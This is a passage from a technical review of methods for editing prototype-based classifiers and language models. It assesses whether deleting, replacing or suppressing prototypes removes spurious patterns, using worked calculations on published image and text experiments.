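The PahNet experiment also lacks a comparison model with the same number of heartbeats added at random. This control matters because a network with few prototypes tends to improve when it gets more of them. When Ming and colleagues varied the number of prototypes in ProSeNet, accuracy rose steeply at first and levelled off at around 40 prototypes for Yelp reviews and 100 for protein sequences. PahNet uses few prototypes so that doctors can read them all, and the paper shows only 11 for its two-class version. Adding nine more could improve such a model regardless of who picked them.

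The filter may also explain part of the gain. If the distances are between embeddings, a heartbeat at a distance of 2 from the nearest prototype has a similarity score of only 0.14 under PahNet's formula. The experts were therefore choosing from the inputs that the model covered worst, and random choices from this group might have produced a similar gain. A fair test of the experts' contribution would compare their choices with random ones from the same filtered set.

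Xie and colleagues acknowledge that few experts took part and that they haven't studied how the number of experts affects the results. They also point out that PahNet processes one heartbeat at a time. Doctors diagnose atrial fibrillation partly from irregular gaps between beats. A prototype of a single heartbeat can't show those gaps, so the experts couldn't add this knowledge to the model.

### Newer work on text

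No later study appears to report how users' edits to prototypes affected a text classifier's predictions. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of networks that compare parts of an input with prototypes, cites two earlier interactive systems. It still lists letting experts add, remove and reweight prototypes as a direction for future research.

The closest recent results for text come from language models. Ley and colleagues report that suppressing selected prototypes removed unwanted behaviours with no measurable loss in the quality of generated text. *Prototype Transformer* reports targeted changes with little effect on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In both cases, the researchers chose a behaviour in advance, checked that it changed, and separately checked the model's general performance. The classifier studies measured general performance but had no target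 behaviour, so they do not show that an edit did what its author wanted.

Average perplexity, like average accuracy, can hide the effects of an edit, which may make some passages easier to predict and others harder. These experiments also did not include the retraining that follows an edit in ProSeNet and iProto-Trex, so they don't show whether retraining would bring back a suppressed behaviour.

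### What unchanged accuracy can mean

Both text classifiers were about as accurate after editing as before. The edits may have been safe, giving people the prototypes they wanted while the model kept working. Or they may have had no effect on the model's predictions and changed only the sentences displayed as prototypes.

The authors can fairly reply to the second reading that they mainly wanted better explanations. Ming and colleagues say they improved interpretability without reducing performance. Friedrich and colleagues argue that people differ about what makes a good explanation, so a model should be able to adopt the explanation a user prefers. If better explanations are the aim, stable accuracy is a good result.

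Ming and colleagues, however, introduce editing as a way to improve performance as well as interpretability, and Friedrich and colleagues hope it will catch models that are right for the wrong reasons. An edit with either aim has to change some predictions, and the accuracy figures don't show how many changed.

ProSeNet's accuracy might well have stayed the same whichever prototypes the researchers had edited. The model had 80 useful prototypes, about twice the number at which its accuracy on Yelp levelled off, so it could probably spare five. In a separate experiment, automatic shortening also made no significant difference to accuracy, though it cut the average Yelp prototype from 20.1 words to 15.1. Models with fewer prototypes to spare can lose accuracy, as the skin-cancer classifier in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* did when ten of its 21 prototypes were removed.

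A third possibility is that the edits changed many predictions but the gains and losses cancelled out. ProSeNet's error rate was about 4.5 per cent before the edits and 4.4 per cent after. The edits could therefore have changed anywhere from 0.1 per cent of predictions (about 20 of the roughly 21,000 test reviews), if the model corrected a few old errors and made no new ones, to 8.9 per cent (almost 1,900 reviews), if it corrected all its old errors and made an entirely new set. For the replacement in iProto-Trex, the same calculation gives a range from 0.14 to 12.6 per cent, assuming classes of equal size. The upper ends are unlikely, since some reviews are hard for any version of a model, but the published figures don't rule out changes to several per cent of predictions.

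Even an edit that worked perfectly could change accuracy only slightly. Suppose sarcastic reviews make up 0.5 per cent of the data and the model misclassifies a fifth of them. Fixing all those errors without affecting anything else would raise accuracy by 0.1 points, the same as the rise in the ProSeNet study. Retraining alone could also produce that rise, even if the edit did nothing.

These results are fairly reassuring about average accuracy for someone who wants more readable prototypes on restaurant reviews, though the evidence that readers benefit consists of only four questions. The results offer almost no guidance on correcting a model's behaviour, because neither text study identifies a group of reviews that its edits should have affected or reports how many predictions changed inside and outside such a group.

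## Removing a prototype that encodes a spurious pattern

In Friedrich and colleagues' restaurant model, the prototype that contributed most to classifying a review about good food and kind service begins "Oliver Rocks! Great hidden gem in the middle of Mandalay!" Its influence may come from its enthusiasm, but it may also come from the names, if "Oliver" or "Mandalay" appears mostly in positive reviews. The published scores aren't enough to tell, but anyone with the model could add the names to neutral reviews and check whether the reviews become more similar to the prototype.

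If a prototype associates the restaurant name "Oliver's" with praise, it encodes a spurious pattern, and the model may classify a complaint about Oliver's as praise. A user who deletes this prototype wants the model's predictions to change.

### How the pattern comes back

In an invented training set of 10,000 reviews, 500 name the restaurant, and 475 of those are positive. Adding the name to a review raises its similarity to the Oliver prototype, which has a class weight of 8, by 0.20. It also raises the review's similarity to each of four other positive prototypes, which each have a weight of 3, by 0.04. The name therefore adds 1.60 + 0.48 = 2.08 to the positive score. Deleting the Oliver prototype reduces this to 0.48.

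Refitting the output layer can then raise the name's effect again. Suppose that without the deleted prototype the model gives the 500 reviews an average 70 per cent chance of being positive, although 95 per cent of them are. If each has a similarity score of 0.6 with one of the remaining prototypes, the average gradient raising that prototype's class weight is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.0075, more than seven times Proto-Trex's L1 coefficient of 0.001. Other reviews near the prototype may push the weight down. But if the four weights rise from 3 to 5, the name adds 0.80 to the positive score, almost 40 per cent of its original effect, even though no prototype on the list mentions the restaurant.

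Other kinds of retraining make it easier for the spurious pattern to return. When an iProto-Trex user asks for a prototype to be relearned, training can move it onto another review of the same restaurant. Retraining ProSeNet's encoder can move every review of Oliver's closer to the prototype "Friendly, welcoming staff", so the pattern returns without any prototype looking suspicious to the user.

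In all these cases, the pattern returns because it still helps predict the labels in the training data. It usually helps on test data from the same source too, so removing it can lower test accuracy even when the edit has worked. The benefit shows only on inputs where the pattern and the class no longer occur together.

Most of the evidence on removing prototypes that encode spurious patterns comes from image classifiers, particularly ProtoPNet, a 2019 design. Each ProtoPNet prototype is a small patch of a training image and belongs to one class. The network compares each prototype with every patch of a new image and uses the best match.

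Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues argue in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) that deleting a faulty prototype from a part-prototype network is a fragile fix. If the remaining prototypes are still being trained, one of them may learn the same pattern. If they are frozen, they may be too poor to use for classification, because once a network can rely on an easy cue, training does little to improve its other prototypes.

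In one study, researchers added coloured squares to bird photographs. For one species, both prototypes responded to the square, so deleting the faulty ones would have left that species with none. The researchers then added a loss term that keeps prototypes apart, but one prototype still responded to the square and the other responded to something irrelevant. These examples each come from a single species. The researchers also inferred from the pictures that accuracy would be poor after deletion, and did not measure it.

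*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* tests a baseline that sets the class weights of unwanted prototypes to zero, then retrains the output layer with a penalty on those weights. The weights grew back during retraining, and their total was larger when more prototypes had been removed this way. Deleting the prototypes outright prevents this particular failure.

### How ProtoPDebug works

ProtoPDebug, the method that Bontempelli and colleagues propose, keeps a record of what the user rejected and penalises any prototype that comes near it. It works in rounds:

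1. For each prototype, the software shows the user the training images that match it best, with the matching area highlighted. The team used five images per prototype for birds and ten for chest X-rays.
2. If the highlighted area is spurious, the software cuts it out, encodes it and adds the vector to a list of things to forget. The user can forbid it for one class or for all.
3. If the area shows something the model ought to use, the software adds it to a list of things to keep.
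4. The software fine-tunes the network with a penalty for each list.
5. The user inspects the new prototypes, and the process repeats until none looks spurious.

With K classes, the two penalties are

L_forget = (1/K) Σ_y max sim(p, f),

L_keep = −(1/K) Σ_y min sim(p, g),

where p ranges over the prototypes of class y, f over the patches to forget for that class and g over the patches to keep. The fine-tuning loss is the network's ordinary loss plus λ_f L_forget + λ_r L_keep, where the two coefficients set the strength of each penalty. The similarity score is

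sim(p, f) = ln[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)],

where d is the distance between p and f, and ε is a tiny constant, 10⁻⁸ in the experiments.

The forgetting penalty can be much larger than the classification loss. The experiment with coloured squares used five classes and a λ_f of 100. A prototype at a squared distance of 0.01 from a forbidden patch has a similarity score of 4.62, which adds 100 × 4.62 / 5, or about 92, to the loss. Assigning equal probability to all five classes gives a cross-entropy loss of only ln 5, or about 1.61. Moving the prototype to a squared distance of 1 lowers the penalty to about 14, so training strongly favours moving it, even if accuracy falls.

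The keeping penalty uses the worst match between any prototype of the class and any patch on the list, so it has the side effect of rewarding every prototype for resembling every patch. Suppose a user keeps a head and a wing whose embeddings are at a squared distance of 4, and one prototype exactly matches each. The worst match is ln(5/4), or 0.22. If both prototypes moved to the midpoint, it would be ln 2, or 0.69, so the penalty is lower for two identical prototypes that are neither head nor wing. The team set λ_r to zero for the birds and used only 0.01 in the last part of the X-ray experiment, so the ordinary loss probably limited this effect.

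In these experiments, the team froze the pretrained encoder. They also turned off projection, which moves each prototype onto the nearest training patch, because they had found that it tended to bring prototypes closer to the spurious pattern. This is a problem for sentence-level text prototypes, which need projection to be readable.

### Tests on birds and chest X-rays

For a controlled test, the team took five species from a standard collection of bird photographs and put a coloured square on every training image of three of them, using a different colour for each species. The test images had no squares, so a network that relied on the squares would do badly.

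ProtoPDebug received three examples at the start of training, one of each square, and matched the test performance of a network trained on clean images. IAIA-BL, an earlier method in which people mark the relevant pixels of individual images, did no better than an uncorrected network when given three marked images. Even with every training image marked, it did not match the network trained on clean images. All the networks scored almost perfectly on the training images, so the problem could not be detected from training accuracy.

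The squares were easy to target because each looked the same wherever it appeared and the researchers knew what to forbid. ProtoPDebug still sometimes learned prototypes of water in the background, which the researchers had not forbidden.

The experiment with laypeople used natural backgrounds. The researchers chose the 20 species for which backgrounds misled the network most and corrected the prototypes of the worst five. In each round, ten new participants decided whether each highlighted patch covered part of the bird or only background. The software treated a patch as spurious if at least 80 per cent of the participants chose background.

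The participants took about six seconds per image and agreed with each other 96 per cent of the time. They found that 19 of 97 patches were background in the first round, 6 of 74 in the second and 3 of 78 in the third, when every prototype passed. Inspecting the ten prototypes took roughly 2,500 judgements, or about four hours of people's time. The ten participants agreed so closely that one person could have done the same inspection in under half an hour.

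The average F1 score on the five species rose from 0.56 to 0.69, though two species improved by 0.26 and another by only 0.01. Activation precision, the share of the prototypes' strongest responses that fell on the bird, rose from 0.68 to 0.90. The main results leave out the other 15 species, so they don't show whether the corrections helped or harmed them.

In the medical test, the network learned to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The positive and negative training images came from different collections, so the network could tell them apart by marks on the image or the position of an arm. The test images came from two other collections. Members of the team gave the feedback themselves and rejected obvious faults such as areas outside the body. F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54 after three rounds of correction.

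The gain is large, but the final score is poor. The test set has 597 positive images and 1,147 negative ones. If the score is the average of the two classes' F1 scores, labelling every image positive gives 0.26, the same as the uncorrected network, and tossing a coin gives 0.49. If it is the F1 score for the positive class alone, labelling every image positive gives 0.51. The corrected network had stopped using some spurious patterns but had learned few useful ones to replace them, and on either reading it scores only slightly better than a trivial rule.

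Without the penalty tied to the list of things to keep, F1 was 0.44 instead of 0.55 after the second correction and 0.40 instead of 0.54 after the third. Repeated forgetting alone seems to have damaged the useful prototypes as well.

*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* independently tests ProtoPDebug on a larger problem, with squares on the training images of 100 out of 200 species. After ProtoPDebug used the feedback of one participant who had found all 27 clearly spurious prototypes, 21 prototypes (6.3 per cent of the model's total) still focused on squares. Across the feedback of all 31 participants, a run took 94 minutes on average. Accuracy rose by 0.8 points on average, but with a standard deviation of 10.4, so some of the corrected models were much worse than the original.

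The researchers were promoting a competing method and ran ProtoPDebug only once per participant. Further rounds might have caught the remaining 21. Even so, the result shows that a penalty discourages relearning but doesn't make it impossible.

### Turning rejected prototypes into antitypes

*But that's not why* (Gerstenberger, Wiegand et al., 2022) uses a similar penalty and measures more closely what happens between rounds. When a user rejects a prototype, its vector stays in the model as an "antitype" that repels all the prototypes, but the method has no list of things to keep. The penalty is the logarithmic similarity score above, rescaled to equal 1 when a prototype and an antitype coincide.

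A second penalty is meant to keep prototypes within the range of values that the encoder produces. The printed formula counts the values outside this range. A count doesn't change when a value moves slightly, so gradient descent can't minimize it. The team presumably used a version that grows as values move further outside the range.

Their network had 2,000 prototypes for 200 bird species. A program simulated the user by rejecting each prototype whose patch did not overlap the bird, according to outlines supplied with the photographs. At the start, about 206 prototypes on average were off the bird. After one round, between 38 and 77 were still off the bird, and all of these had moved to a different patch of background. The number reached zero after five rounds.

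Accuracy fell from 77.8 to 74.9 per cent. The team also tried removing the 206 or so prototypes and retraining the output layer, which gave 77.6 per cent, not significantly different from the original. The warning that deletion leaves only poor prototypes seems not to apply here, because this network had ten prototypes per species and most were already on the bird, whereas the networks with coloured squares had two per species and a cue that predicted the species perfectly.

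Removal therefore seems the better choice if accuracy on similar photographs is the only aim. Repelling the prototypes does more to change which parts of the image the network uses. It raised the number of prototypes whose patch lay at least three-quarters on the bird from 1,077 to 1,583, while removal only took out those that missed the bird entirely. Some of the lost accuracy may also have come from the background rather than the bird, since open sea does make some species more likely. The experiment has no test images with misleading backgrounds, so it can't show whether the revised network is more reliable on those.

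Gerstenberger and colleagues estimate that the user would need 350 clicks, whereas the alternative is to outline the bird in 6,200 training images. That estimate includes only the clicks to reject prototypes, but the user must also inspect them. Five passes through 2,000 prototypes would require 10,000 inspections, which would take nearly 17 hours at six seconds each. Viewing the prototypes as a page of thumbnails would be faster, and after the first round the user could check only those that had moved.

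### Learning a reward model from ratings

R3 reduces the number of prototypes people have to inspect by training a second network to predict how people would rate them. In *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining* (Li, Netzorg and colleagues, 2024), six crowd workers rated each of 700 image-prototype pairs from 1 to 5. The ratings depended mainly on how much of the highlighted area lay on the bird.

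They turned 500 of these ratings into about 49,000 comparisons and trained a reward model on them. The model takes an image with a highlighted area and returns a score, which should be higher for areas people prefer. On comparisons from the other 200 ratings, its scores matched people's preferences 90 per cent of the time, though the team had left out pairs with nearly equal ratings.

R3 then changes the prototypes in three steps:

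- **Reweighing** moves a mediocre prototype towards the image patches on which the reward model scores it highly. It does little for a prototype that already sits on the background, because the nearest patches are background too.
- **Reselection** replaces the worst prototypes. The software draws random patches from images of the same class until one scores above a threshold.
- **Retraining** fits the whole network again with its ordinary loss, so that the encoder and class weights suit the new prototypes.

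The table gives the results for five encoders with ten prototypes per species. "Changed" means after reweighing and reselection but before retraining.

| Encoder | Accuracy: original, changed, retrained | Activation precision: original, changed, retrained |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 77.6, 50.4, 79.6 | 63.1, 82.7, 81.6 |
| ResNet-34 | 78.7, 58.1, 80.2 | 85.6, 90.3, 92.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 78.5, 56.4, 80.3 | 71.5, 83.7, 83.5 |
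| DenseNet-121 | 79.6, 54.7, 80.4 | 66.2, 86.7, 89.4 |
| DenseNet-161 | 79.8, 62.8, 79.5 | 82.6, 87.6, 87.6 |

The right-hand column is good evidence that prototypes don't always relearn a spurious pattern. The last step used the original loss and training images, with no penalty for returning to the background, and the prototypes mostly stayed on the bird. One likely reason is that a background is a much weaker cue than a coloured square. The prototypes also started retraining from good positions, where small changes toward the background would have barely reduced the loss.

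The gains in accuracy are harder to interpret because Li and colleagues don't compare R3 with a network that had the same extra training but kept its old prototypes. They also report a higher average reward, but those scores come from the same reward model that guided the changes. Activation precision is a better check because it uses outlines of the birds instead of the reward model.

R3 needed about 4,200 individual ratings, which it then used for thousands of prototypes. It lowered the networks' combined accuracy from 82.9 to 77.7 per cent with 100 rated pairs, but raised it to 84.4 per cent with 500. A new subject also needs new ratings, as the team found when they moved from birds to cars. To remove a single prototype that encodes a restaurant's name, a user would do better to reject it directly.

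### What carries over to text

The experiments in these papers all use images, so what follows is inference. Bontempelli and colleagues do discuss a text model, iProto-Trex, which they describe as "prone to relapse" because it has no forgetting penalty. They expect that adding one would be straightforward and would fix the problem, but they don't try it.

The penalty would probably help when iProto-Trex relearns a prototype, since it could keep the new prototype away from the rejected text. It would have no effect after a hard edit, because only the class weights can change then and the penalty doesn't depend on them.

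It is also hard to specify what to forbid. A coloured square is easy to cut out of a photograph and encode alone, but a sentence-level prototype has one vector for the whole text. Forbidding "Oliver Rocks! Great hidden gem" therefore forbids the praise along with the name. If positive prototypes are as similar to one another as the negative ones in this model, the penalty would push them all away from ordinary praise. Encoding "Oliver" alone may forbid too little, because the vector of a single name may be far from that of a review containing it.

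Comparing pairs of texts may isolate the name better. A developer could encode many reviews twice, once with "Oliver's" and once with "the restaurant", and average the difference between the two vectors after scaling each to length 1. Call this average δ. In the sentence-level model with cosine similarity, the name shifts the margin by

(V_pos − V_neg)·δ,

on average, where V_pos and V_neg are the fixed class vectors obtained by adding up the prototypes times their class weights. Adding the square of this number to the loss would discourage all the prototypes from using the name at once, and refitting the output layer would remain a convex problem. The average could still hide differences between contexts, since "Oliver's never fails" and "Oliver's failed again" may shift by quite different amounts.

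Prototypes made of a few words seem closer to image patches, but their vectors also depend on the rest of the sentence. Friedrich and colleagues point out that this wider context is stored in the embeddings and is hard to display. A prototype shown as "great times" could therefore also encode the name of a restaurant mentioned ten words earlier. When the team let an attention layer choose the words, it tended to pick punctuation and common function words, which depend heavily on context. A user who sees only a comma can't tell whether to reject the prototype.

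People may also find the judgement harder to make for text. Almost everyone can tell a bird from the sky, but it is less clear whether "hidden gem in the middle of Mandalay" expresses an opinion or just a location. Annotators would probably agree less than 96 per cent of the time.

However, text training data are much easier to change than images. Replacing a restaurant's name with "the restaurant" in 500 reviews takes one search-and-replace command, while masking the background of 6,200 photographs takes weeks. If the developer replaces the name before retraining and does the same in new reviews, the model can't use the name through a prototype, a class weight or the encoder. This also works for an event log in which one code identifies the garage, but not for a faint hum that runs through every recording from one device.

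Other words may still identify the restaurant. If reviews of Oliver's often mention the same chef, street or signature dish, those words predict a positive rating almost as well as the name did, and the retrained classifier can use them instead. Similarly, the prototypes in the bird network moved from one patch of background to another. The user would have to look for such substitutes after each round of retraining. A dish is harder to judge than a name, because praise for it may be what the classifier should use.

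## Changing prototypes without retraining the network

Removing a spurious pattern can take several rounds of deleting prototypes, retraining and checking what has replaced them. Few users will finish if each round takes hours, and the wait is often longer because the expert who spots the fault has to ask an engineer to change the training code. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* calls this delay an "interaction bottleneck" and estimates that a few rounds can take days or weeks. Retraining may also undo the edit, as it did when the class weights of unwanted prototypes increased again despite a penalty.

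### Choosing from output layers computed in advance

The paper's own method, Proto-RSet, starts from a trained image classifier and freezes its encoder and prototypes, so that only the class weights can change. Many choices of class weights give almost the same training loss. The Rashomon set contains every model whose loss is below a chosen limit θ. Proto-RSet approximates this set once, then finds a model in the set that satisfies each edit.

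Fitting the class weights is a convex problem, so gradient descent can find the best weights, w*. Near w*, the loss is approximately

ℓ(w) ≈ ℓ(w*) + ½(w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. There is no first-order term because the slope at w* is zero. The weights for which this expression is at most θ form an ellipsoid centred on w*. In most of the experiments, θ was 10 per cent above the lowest loss.

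Deleting prototype j adds the constraint w_j = 0. The weights in the ellipsoid that satisfy this constraint form a flat slice that is itself a smaller ellipsoid, so the user can delete more prototypes in the same way. If no weights in the ellipsoid satisfy the constraint, the software warns that every model in the set uses that prototype.

Under the approximation, the smallest possible rise in loss from a deletion is

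(w_j*)² / (2[H⁻¹]_jj).

How much deleting a prototype increases the loss depends on how well other prototypes can replace it. In a two-class model, the entry of H for two prototypes of the same class is their co-usage averaged over the training inputs, with each input weighted by P(1 − P). Suppose two positive prototypes each have a weight of 3, their diagonal entries in H are 0.02, the entry linking them is 0.016, and the lowest loss is 0.40. Deleting one and raising the other's weight to 5.4 increases the loss by 0.032, to 0.432, which is within the limit of 0.44. If the two prototypes responded to entirely different inputs, the deletion would increase the loss by 0.09, to 0.49, and the software would reject it.

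The published examples show the same kind of compensation. When the researchers deleted one prototype for the least auklet, a seabird, the weight of another rose from 5.01 to 9.03.

A user can also require a prototype to have a weight of at least α. This constraint cuts off part of the ellipsoid, so the remaining set is no longer an ellipsoid. The software therefore handles deletions first, then searches for the weights with the lowest approximate loss that satisfy all the minimums. If their loss exceeds the limit, the set contains no suitable model.

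### What the guarantee covers

A deleted prototype has a weight of zero, so it can't contribute to any prediction. The guarantee about performance is weaker because it applies to an approximation of the training loss.

For example, suppose a model has one prototype that matches every input perfectly, and 90 per cent of the data are positive. The best weight is 2.20 and the loss is 0.325, so a 10 per cent allowance sets the limit at 0.358. Under the approximation, the weight can fall to 1.35, where the true loss is 0.366, slightly over the limit. If the prototype is deleted, the approximation gives a loss of 0.54, but the true loss is 0.69. The approximation is accurate only for small changes, but a developer who has stored the similarity scores can quickly calculate the true loss of any proposed model.

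Training loss rises when the model stops using a spurious pattern, so the software may block the user from deleting the prototype they most want to remove. The researchers raised the allowance to 20 per cent for their user study because its training images contained misleading squares.

The warning proved useful in the skin-cancer example. Deleting nine of the 21 prototypes changed test accuracy from 70.4 to 71.0 per cent. The software rejected a tenth deletion, and when the researchers made it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9 per cent.

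Other prototypes can still take over the deleted one's role despite the guarantee, because the centre of the slice is close to where a full refit of the output layer would end up. If a user deleted the Oliver prototype this way, some of the restaurant name's effect would probably return.

The same geometry could, in principle, constrain the name's average effect on the positive margin. Let δ_i be the average change in the similarity score for prototype i when "Oliver's" replaces "the restaurant". If each prototype counts for one class, the name's average effect is the sum of w_iδ_i over the positive prototypes minus the same sum over the negative ones. Setting this difference to zero defines another flat slice through the ellipsoid, which the software could search as it does for a deletion. The researchers tested only constraints on individual prototypes.

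### Speed, accuracy and the user study

The team tested Proto-RSet on three image datasets with six encoders each. Tuning and training each original network took 72 hours of processor time. Computing the set then took less than 20 minutes in all 18 cases, and each deletion took a few seconds at most. Test accuracy stayed level or rose slightly as the team deleted up to 100 prototypes at random.

Deleting prototypes and fully refitting the remaining class weights, as iProto-Trex does, also preserved accuracy. This method likewise guarantees that deleted prototypes have zero weight, so Proto-RSet's advantages are its speed and its warning about harmful deletions.

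The 31 participants in the bird study used Proto-RSet to delete an average of 81 of the 1,509 prototypes, three times as many as the 27 that clearly focused on coloured squares. Accuracy fell by only 0.5 points on average, compared with 6.4 points when the researchers set the same prototypes' weights to zero and adjusted nothing else. The results exclude another 20 people who had found too few faulty prototypes or deleted too many sound ones, so they come from fairly careful users.

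Proto-RSet's computation took 2.1 minutes per participant, compared with 8.4 minutes for one retraining of the output layer and over an hour and a half for ProtoPDebug. The whole task took 33.6 minutes, most of which participants spent looking at prototypes. For someone who makes all the deletions at once, retraining the output layer at the end would take only about six minutes longer than using Proto-RSet. Proto-RSet saves much more time for someone who wants to see the result of each deletion before choosing the next.

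The study doesn't show that the corrected models were better at recognising birds. The validation images contained no squares, so prototypes that matched squares probably had little effect on how those images were classified, before or after the edits. A more demanding test would be to put one species' square on photographs of another and count how many predictions changed.

### Using Proto-RSet on text

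Proto-RSet works with any prototype network whose last step is a softmax over a linear layer of similarity scores. ProSeNet and the sentence-level version of Proto-Trex meet this condition, but ProtoryNet's recurrent model doesn't. To use it, the developer would have to freeze the encoder after training and keep the training labels and similarity scores.

Memory is a problem for the image models but not for small text classifiers. An image model with 2,000 prototypes and 200 classes has 400,000 class weights, so H has 160 billion entries and needs 640 gigabytes at four bytes each. (The paper gives 5.12 terabytes, apparently by counting bits as bytes.) Connecting each prototype only to its own class reduced this to 16 megabytes. A text classifier with ten prototypes and two classes does not need this restriction, because it has 20 class weights and H has only 400 entries.

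Proto-Trex's L1 penalty has no second derivative at zero, so the developer would have to replace it in the training loss with a penalty on squared weights, as the image researchers did. Keeping every class weight non-negative would also require one constraint per weight, which is easy to add for only 20 weights.

Refitting such a small output layer is already fast, so the main benefit for text would be letting users require a minimum weight. A user who adds "The food is good" could require it to count towards the positive class with a weight of at least 2, instead of leaving the weight to the training data. The software would then show how much this raises the training loss.

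### Turning prototypes down in a language model

A transformer language model turns the text so far into an internal state z, and a matrix U converts z into a score for every possible next token. PRISM, the architecture that Ley and colleagues use for their prototype language models, splits the state into two parts:

z = Σ a_i p_i + r.

Here a_i is the cosine similarity between z and an active prototype p_i, and r is the residual. The token scores are then

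Uz = Σ a_i(Up_i) + Ur.

Each prototype therefore has a fixed list of token scores, Up_i, which gets more weight the more similar the state is to the prototype. One prototype responds to phrases such as "aims to build a sense of" and gives higher scores to "purpose", "belonging" and "ownership".

In a small model trained on children's stories, removing all the prototype contributions raised the validation loss from 1.25 to 9.33, while removing the residual raised it to 1.89. The predictions depend mostly on the prototypes, but the residual contributes enough that it could preserve part of a behaviour a user is trying to remove.

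Ley and colleagues tested suppression on sexual content in a model with 16,384 prototypes. They selected 86 of them by comparing each prototype's highest-scoring tokens with a list of keywords, then added

−5 Σ a_i(Up_i)

to the token scores at each step, with the sum running over the selected prototypes. This goes well beyond deletion. If a selected prototype adds 2 points to a word's score, deleting it would remove those 2 points, but suppression subtracts 10 and leaves a net contribution of −8. The calculation also uses the similarities of selected prototypes that are not currently active, so it can lower scores to which they were contributing nothing.

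The team generated 50,000 pairs of texts, with and without suppression, from prompts designed to elicit sexual content. Another language model rated the sexual content and the writing quality, each from 0 to 2. With suppression, the average sexual content rating fell from 0.668 to 0.154, while writing quality stayed at about 1.0. Quality also stayed steady at weaker settings, but fell sharply when the team increased the suppression strength from 5 to 20.

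Some texts changed in the wrong direction, which the averages don't show. Of the 17,170 texts that had no sexual content without suppression, 2,060 (12 per cent) had some when suppression was applied. They make up more than a quarter of all the texts with sexual content under suppression. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because a different word early on can change the rest of a text. Generating a second set of texts without suppression would show how often such changes happen by chance.

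The choice of prompts also leaves the effect on ordinary writing unknown. Some of the selected prototypes covered general language about gender, and one raised the probability of "woman", "female" and "transgender" as well as "sex". Suppressing it could make those words less likely in a medical article. One published example moved from sexual images to camera settings, which satisfies the content filter but changes the subject.

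In the same paper, controllers adjust prototype contributions for a particular task, but most of their average gain came from one of four multiple-choice tests. Accuracy on that test rose by 6.4 points, compared with an average of 1.5 on the other three. Tasks with only two possible answers showed no consistent gain, so the method may not help classify reviews as positive or negative.

### Editing a bank of examples

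A model can also look up examples in a bank outside the network, and adding or deleting an example there requires no training. In *Revision Transformers*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) built such a system for questions about right and wrong. Three of them had also worked on iProto-Trex.

The system encodes a question and finds the most similar entry in the bank. If their cosine similarity is above 0.875, it puts the entry in front of the question and passes both to a language model. If no entry is similar enough, it tells the user and asks for a new entry. In the main experiments, each entry contained a question and its answer, so the user supplied the equivalent of both a prototype's text and its class.

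The team tested the entry "Aircrafts pollute the environment" on three questions:

| Question | Similarity to the entry | Answer without the entry | Answer with the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do aircrafts pollute the environment? | 0.94 | No | Yes |
| Are aircrafts bad for the environment? | 0.90 | No | Yes |
| What is the fastest option to travel to New York? | 0.69 | A direct flight | Flying |

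The edit affected a paraphrase but not a more distant question. The last row is an easy test, though, because pollution doesn't affect which route is fastest. "Should I fly to New York?" would better show how far the entry's influence extends.

When the system uses only one entry per question, it is easy to determine which questions an edit can affect. Deleting an entry can affect only the questions for which it was the best match. Those questions then use the next most similar entry, or none if no other is similar enough. A new entry affects only the questions that are closer to it than to any existing entry and whose similarity to it is above the threshold. No class weights change to compensate, although a near-duplicate of a deleted entry can still produce the same answer.

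The edit may still fail, because the language model can either not use the entry or interpret it incorrectly. The answers agreed with the moral judgements in a large dataset 63 per cent of the time without a bank and 86 per cent with a bank of 398,468 entries. A selection of 29,825 entries did equally well, and adding about 3,000 entries for poorly covered questions raised agreement to 91 per cent.

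Friedrich and colleagues simulated the users by taking entries from the dataset's training and validation questions, which probably resemble the test questions more closely than real users' entries would. The banks are also far too large to read in full, whereas a user can read all ten prototypes of a restaurant classifier in a minute.

### Spreading a few examples across a collection

*Scalable Semantic Steering of Embedding Projections* (Liu, Krokos and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to rearrange a map of documents. The map places documents with similar embeddings close together, but this arrangement may not match the categories that matter to the user. The user selects a few examples of each category, and the method moves the other documents accordingly.

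First, a language model writes a short description of each group. The software averages the embeddings of the group's examples, combines the result with the embedding of the description, and uses this as the group's prototype. It then compares every document with every prototype. If s is the cosine similarity between them, the strength of the match is

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−20(s − b))).

The threshold b is halfway between the prototype's average similarity to its own examples and its average similarity to other groups' examples. A document whose similarity is 0.05 above the threshold has a match strength of 0.73, while one 0.05 below it has 0.27. The software keeps the encoder fixed and adjusts only the embeddings of documents whose strongest match is at least 0.20. It shifts each embedding towards the matching prototype, or towards a blend if several prototypes match about equally well. The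 new embedding is an average of the old one and this target, with the target weighted at 0.9 times the match strength.

The main test used about 5,000 articles on COVID-19 in four categories, with five examples per category. Using these 20 examples, the method changed the embeddings of 88 per cent of the articles. It matched 79 per cent of those most strongly with the correct category and the rest, roughly 930 articles, with a wrong one. Redrawing the map can also move articles whose embeddings stayed the same.

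Having a language model judge every article separately was more accurate, with 90 per cent of the assigned articles in the correct category, but it cost about $32, compared with 2.5 cents for the new method. Adding the descriptions to the examples raised accuracy from 64 to 70 per cent, counting unassigned articles as errors.

Liu and colleagues drew the examples from articles whose correct categories they already knew, and note that real users may choose less representative examples. The method arranges a map and has not been tested as a classifier. But combining an example with a description might also help when a user writes a prototype, because "Friendly, welcoming staff" alone doesn't show whether the user means good service in general or only friendliness.

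### Speed, certainty and reach compared

| Method | Time per edit | What is certain | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | Seconds, after up to 20 minutes of preparation | A deleted prototype has no weight | Potentially any input, because other class weights change |
| Suppression in PRISM | A small extra calculation for each token | The selected prototypes' contributions change by the chosen amount | Any text with a positive similarity to a selected prototype |
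| Revision Transformers | The time to encode and store an entry | The entry is in the bank or out of it | Questions for which it is the best match above the threshold |
| Semantic steering | One call to a language model and a recalculation of the map | The user's examples help to define the prototypes | Most of the collection in the published test |

The example bank is the best choice when an edit must not affect unrelated inputs, but it offers the least protection against a bad edit. Friedrich and colleagues point out that a malicious user could reverse the meaning of an entry, which would remain just as similar to the same questions. Proto-RSet would warn the user if an edit conflicted strongly with the training data, but that warning could also discourage a user who was right to remove a spurious pattern.

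## Testing an edit before relying on it

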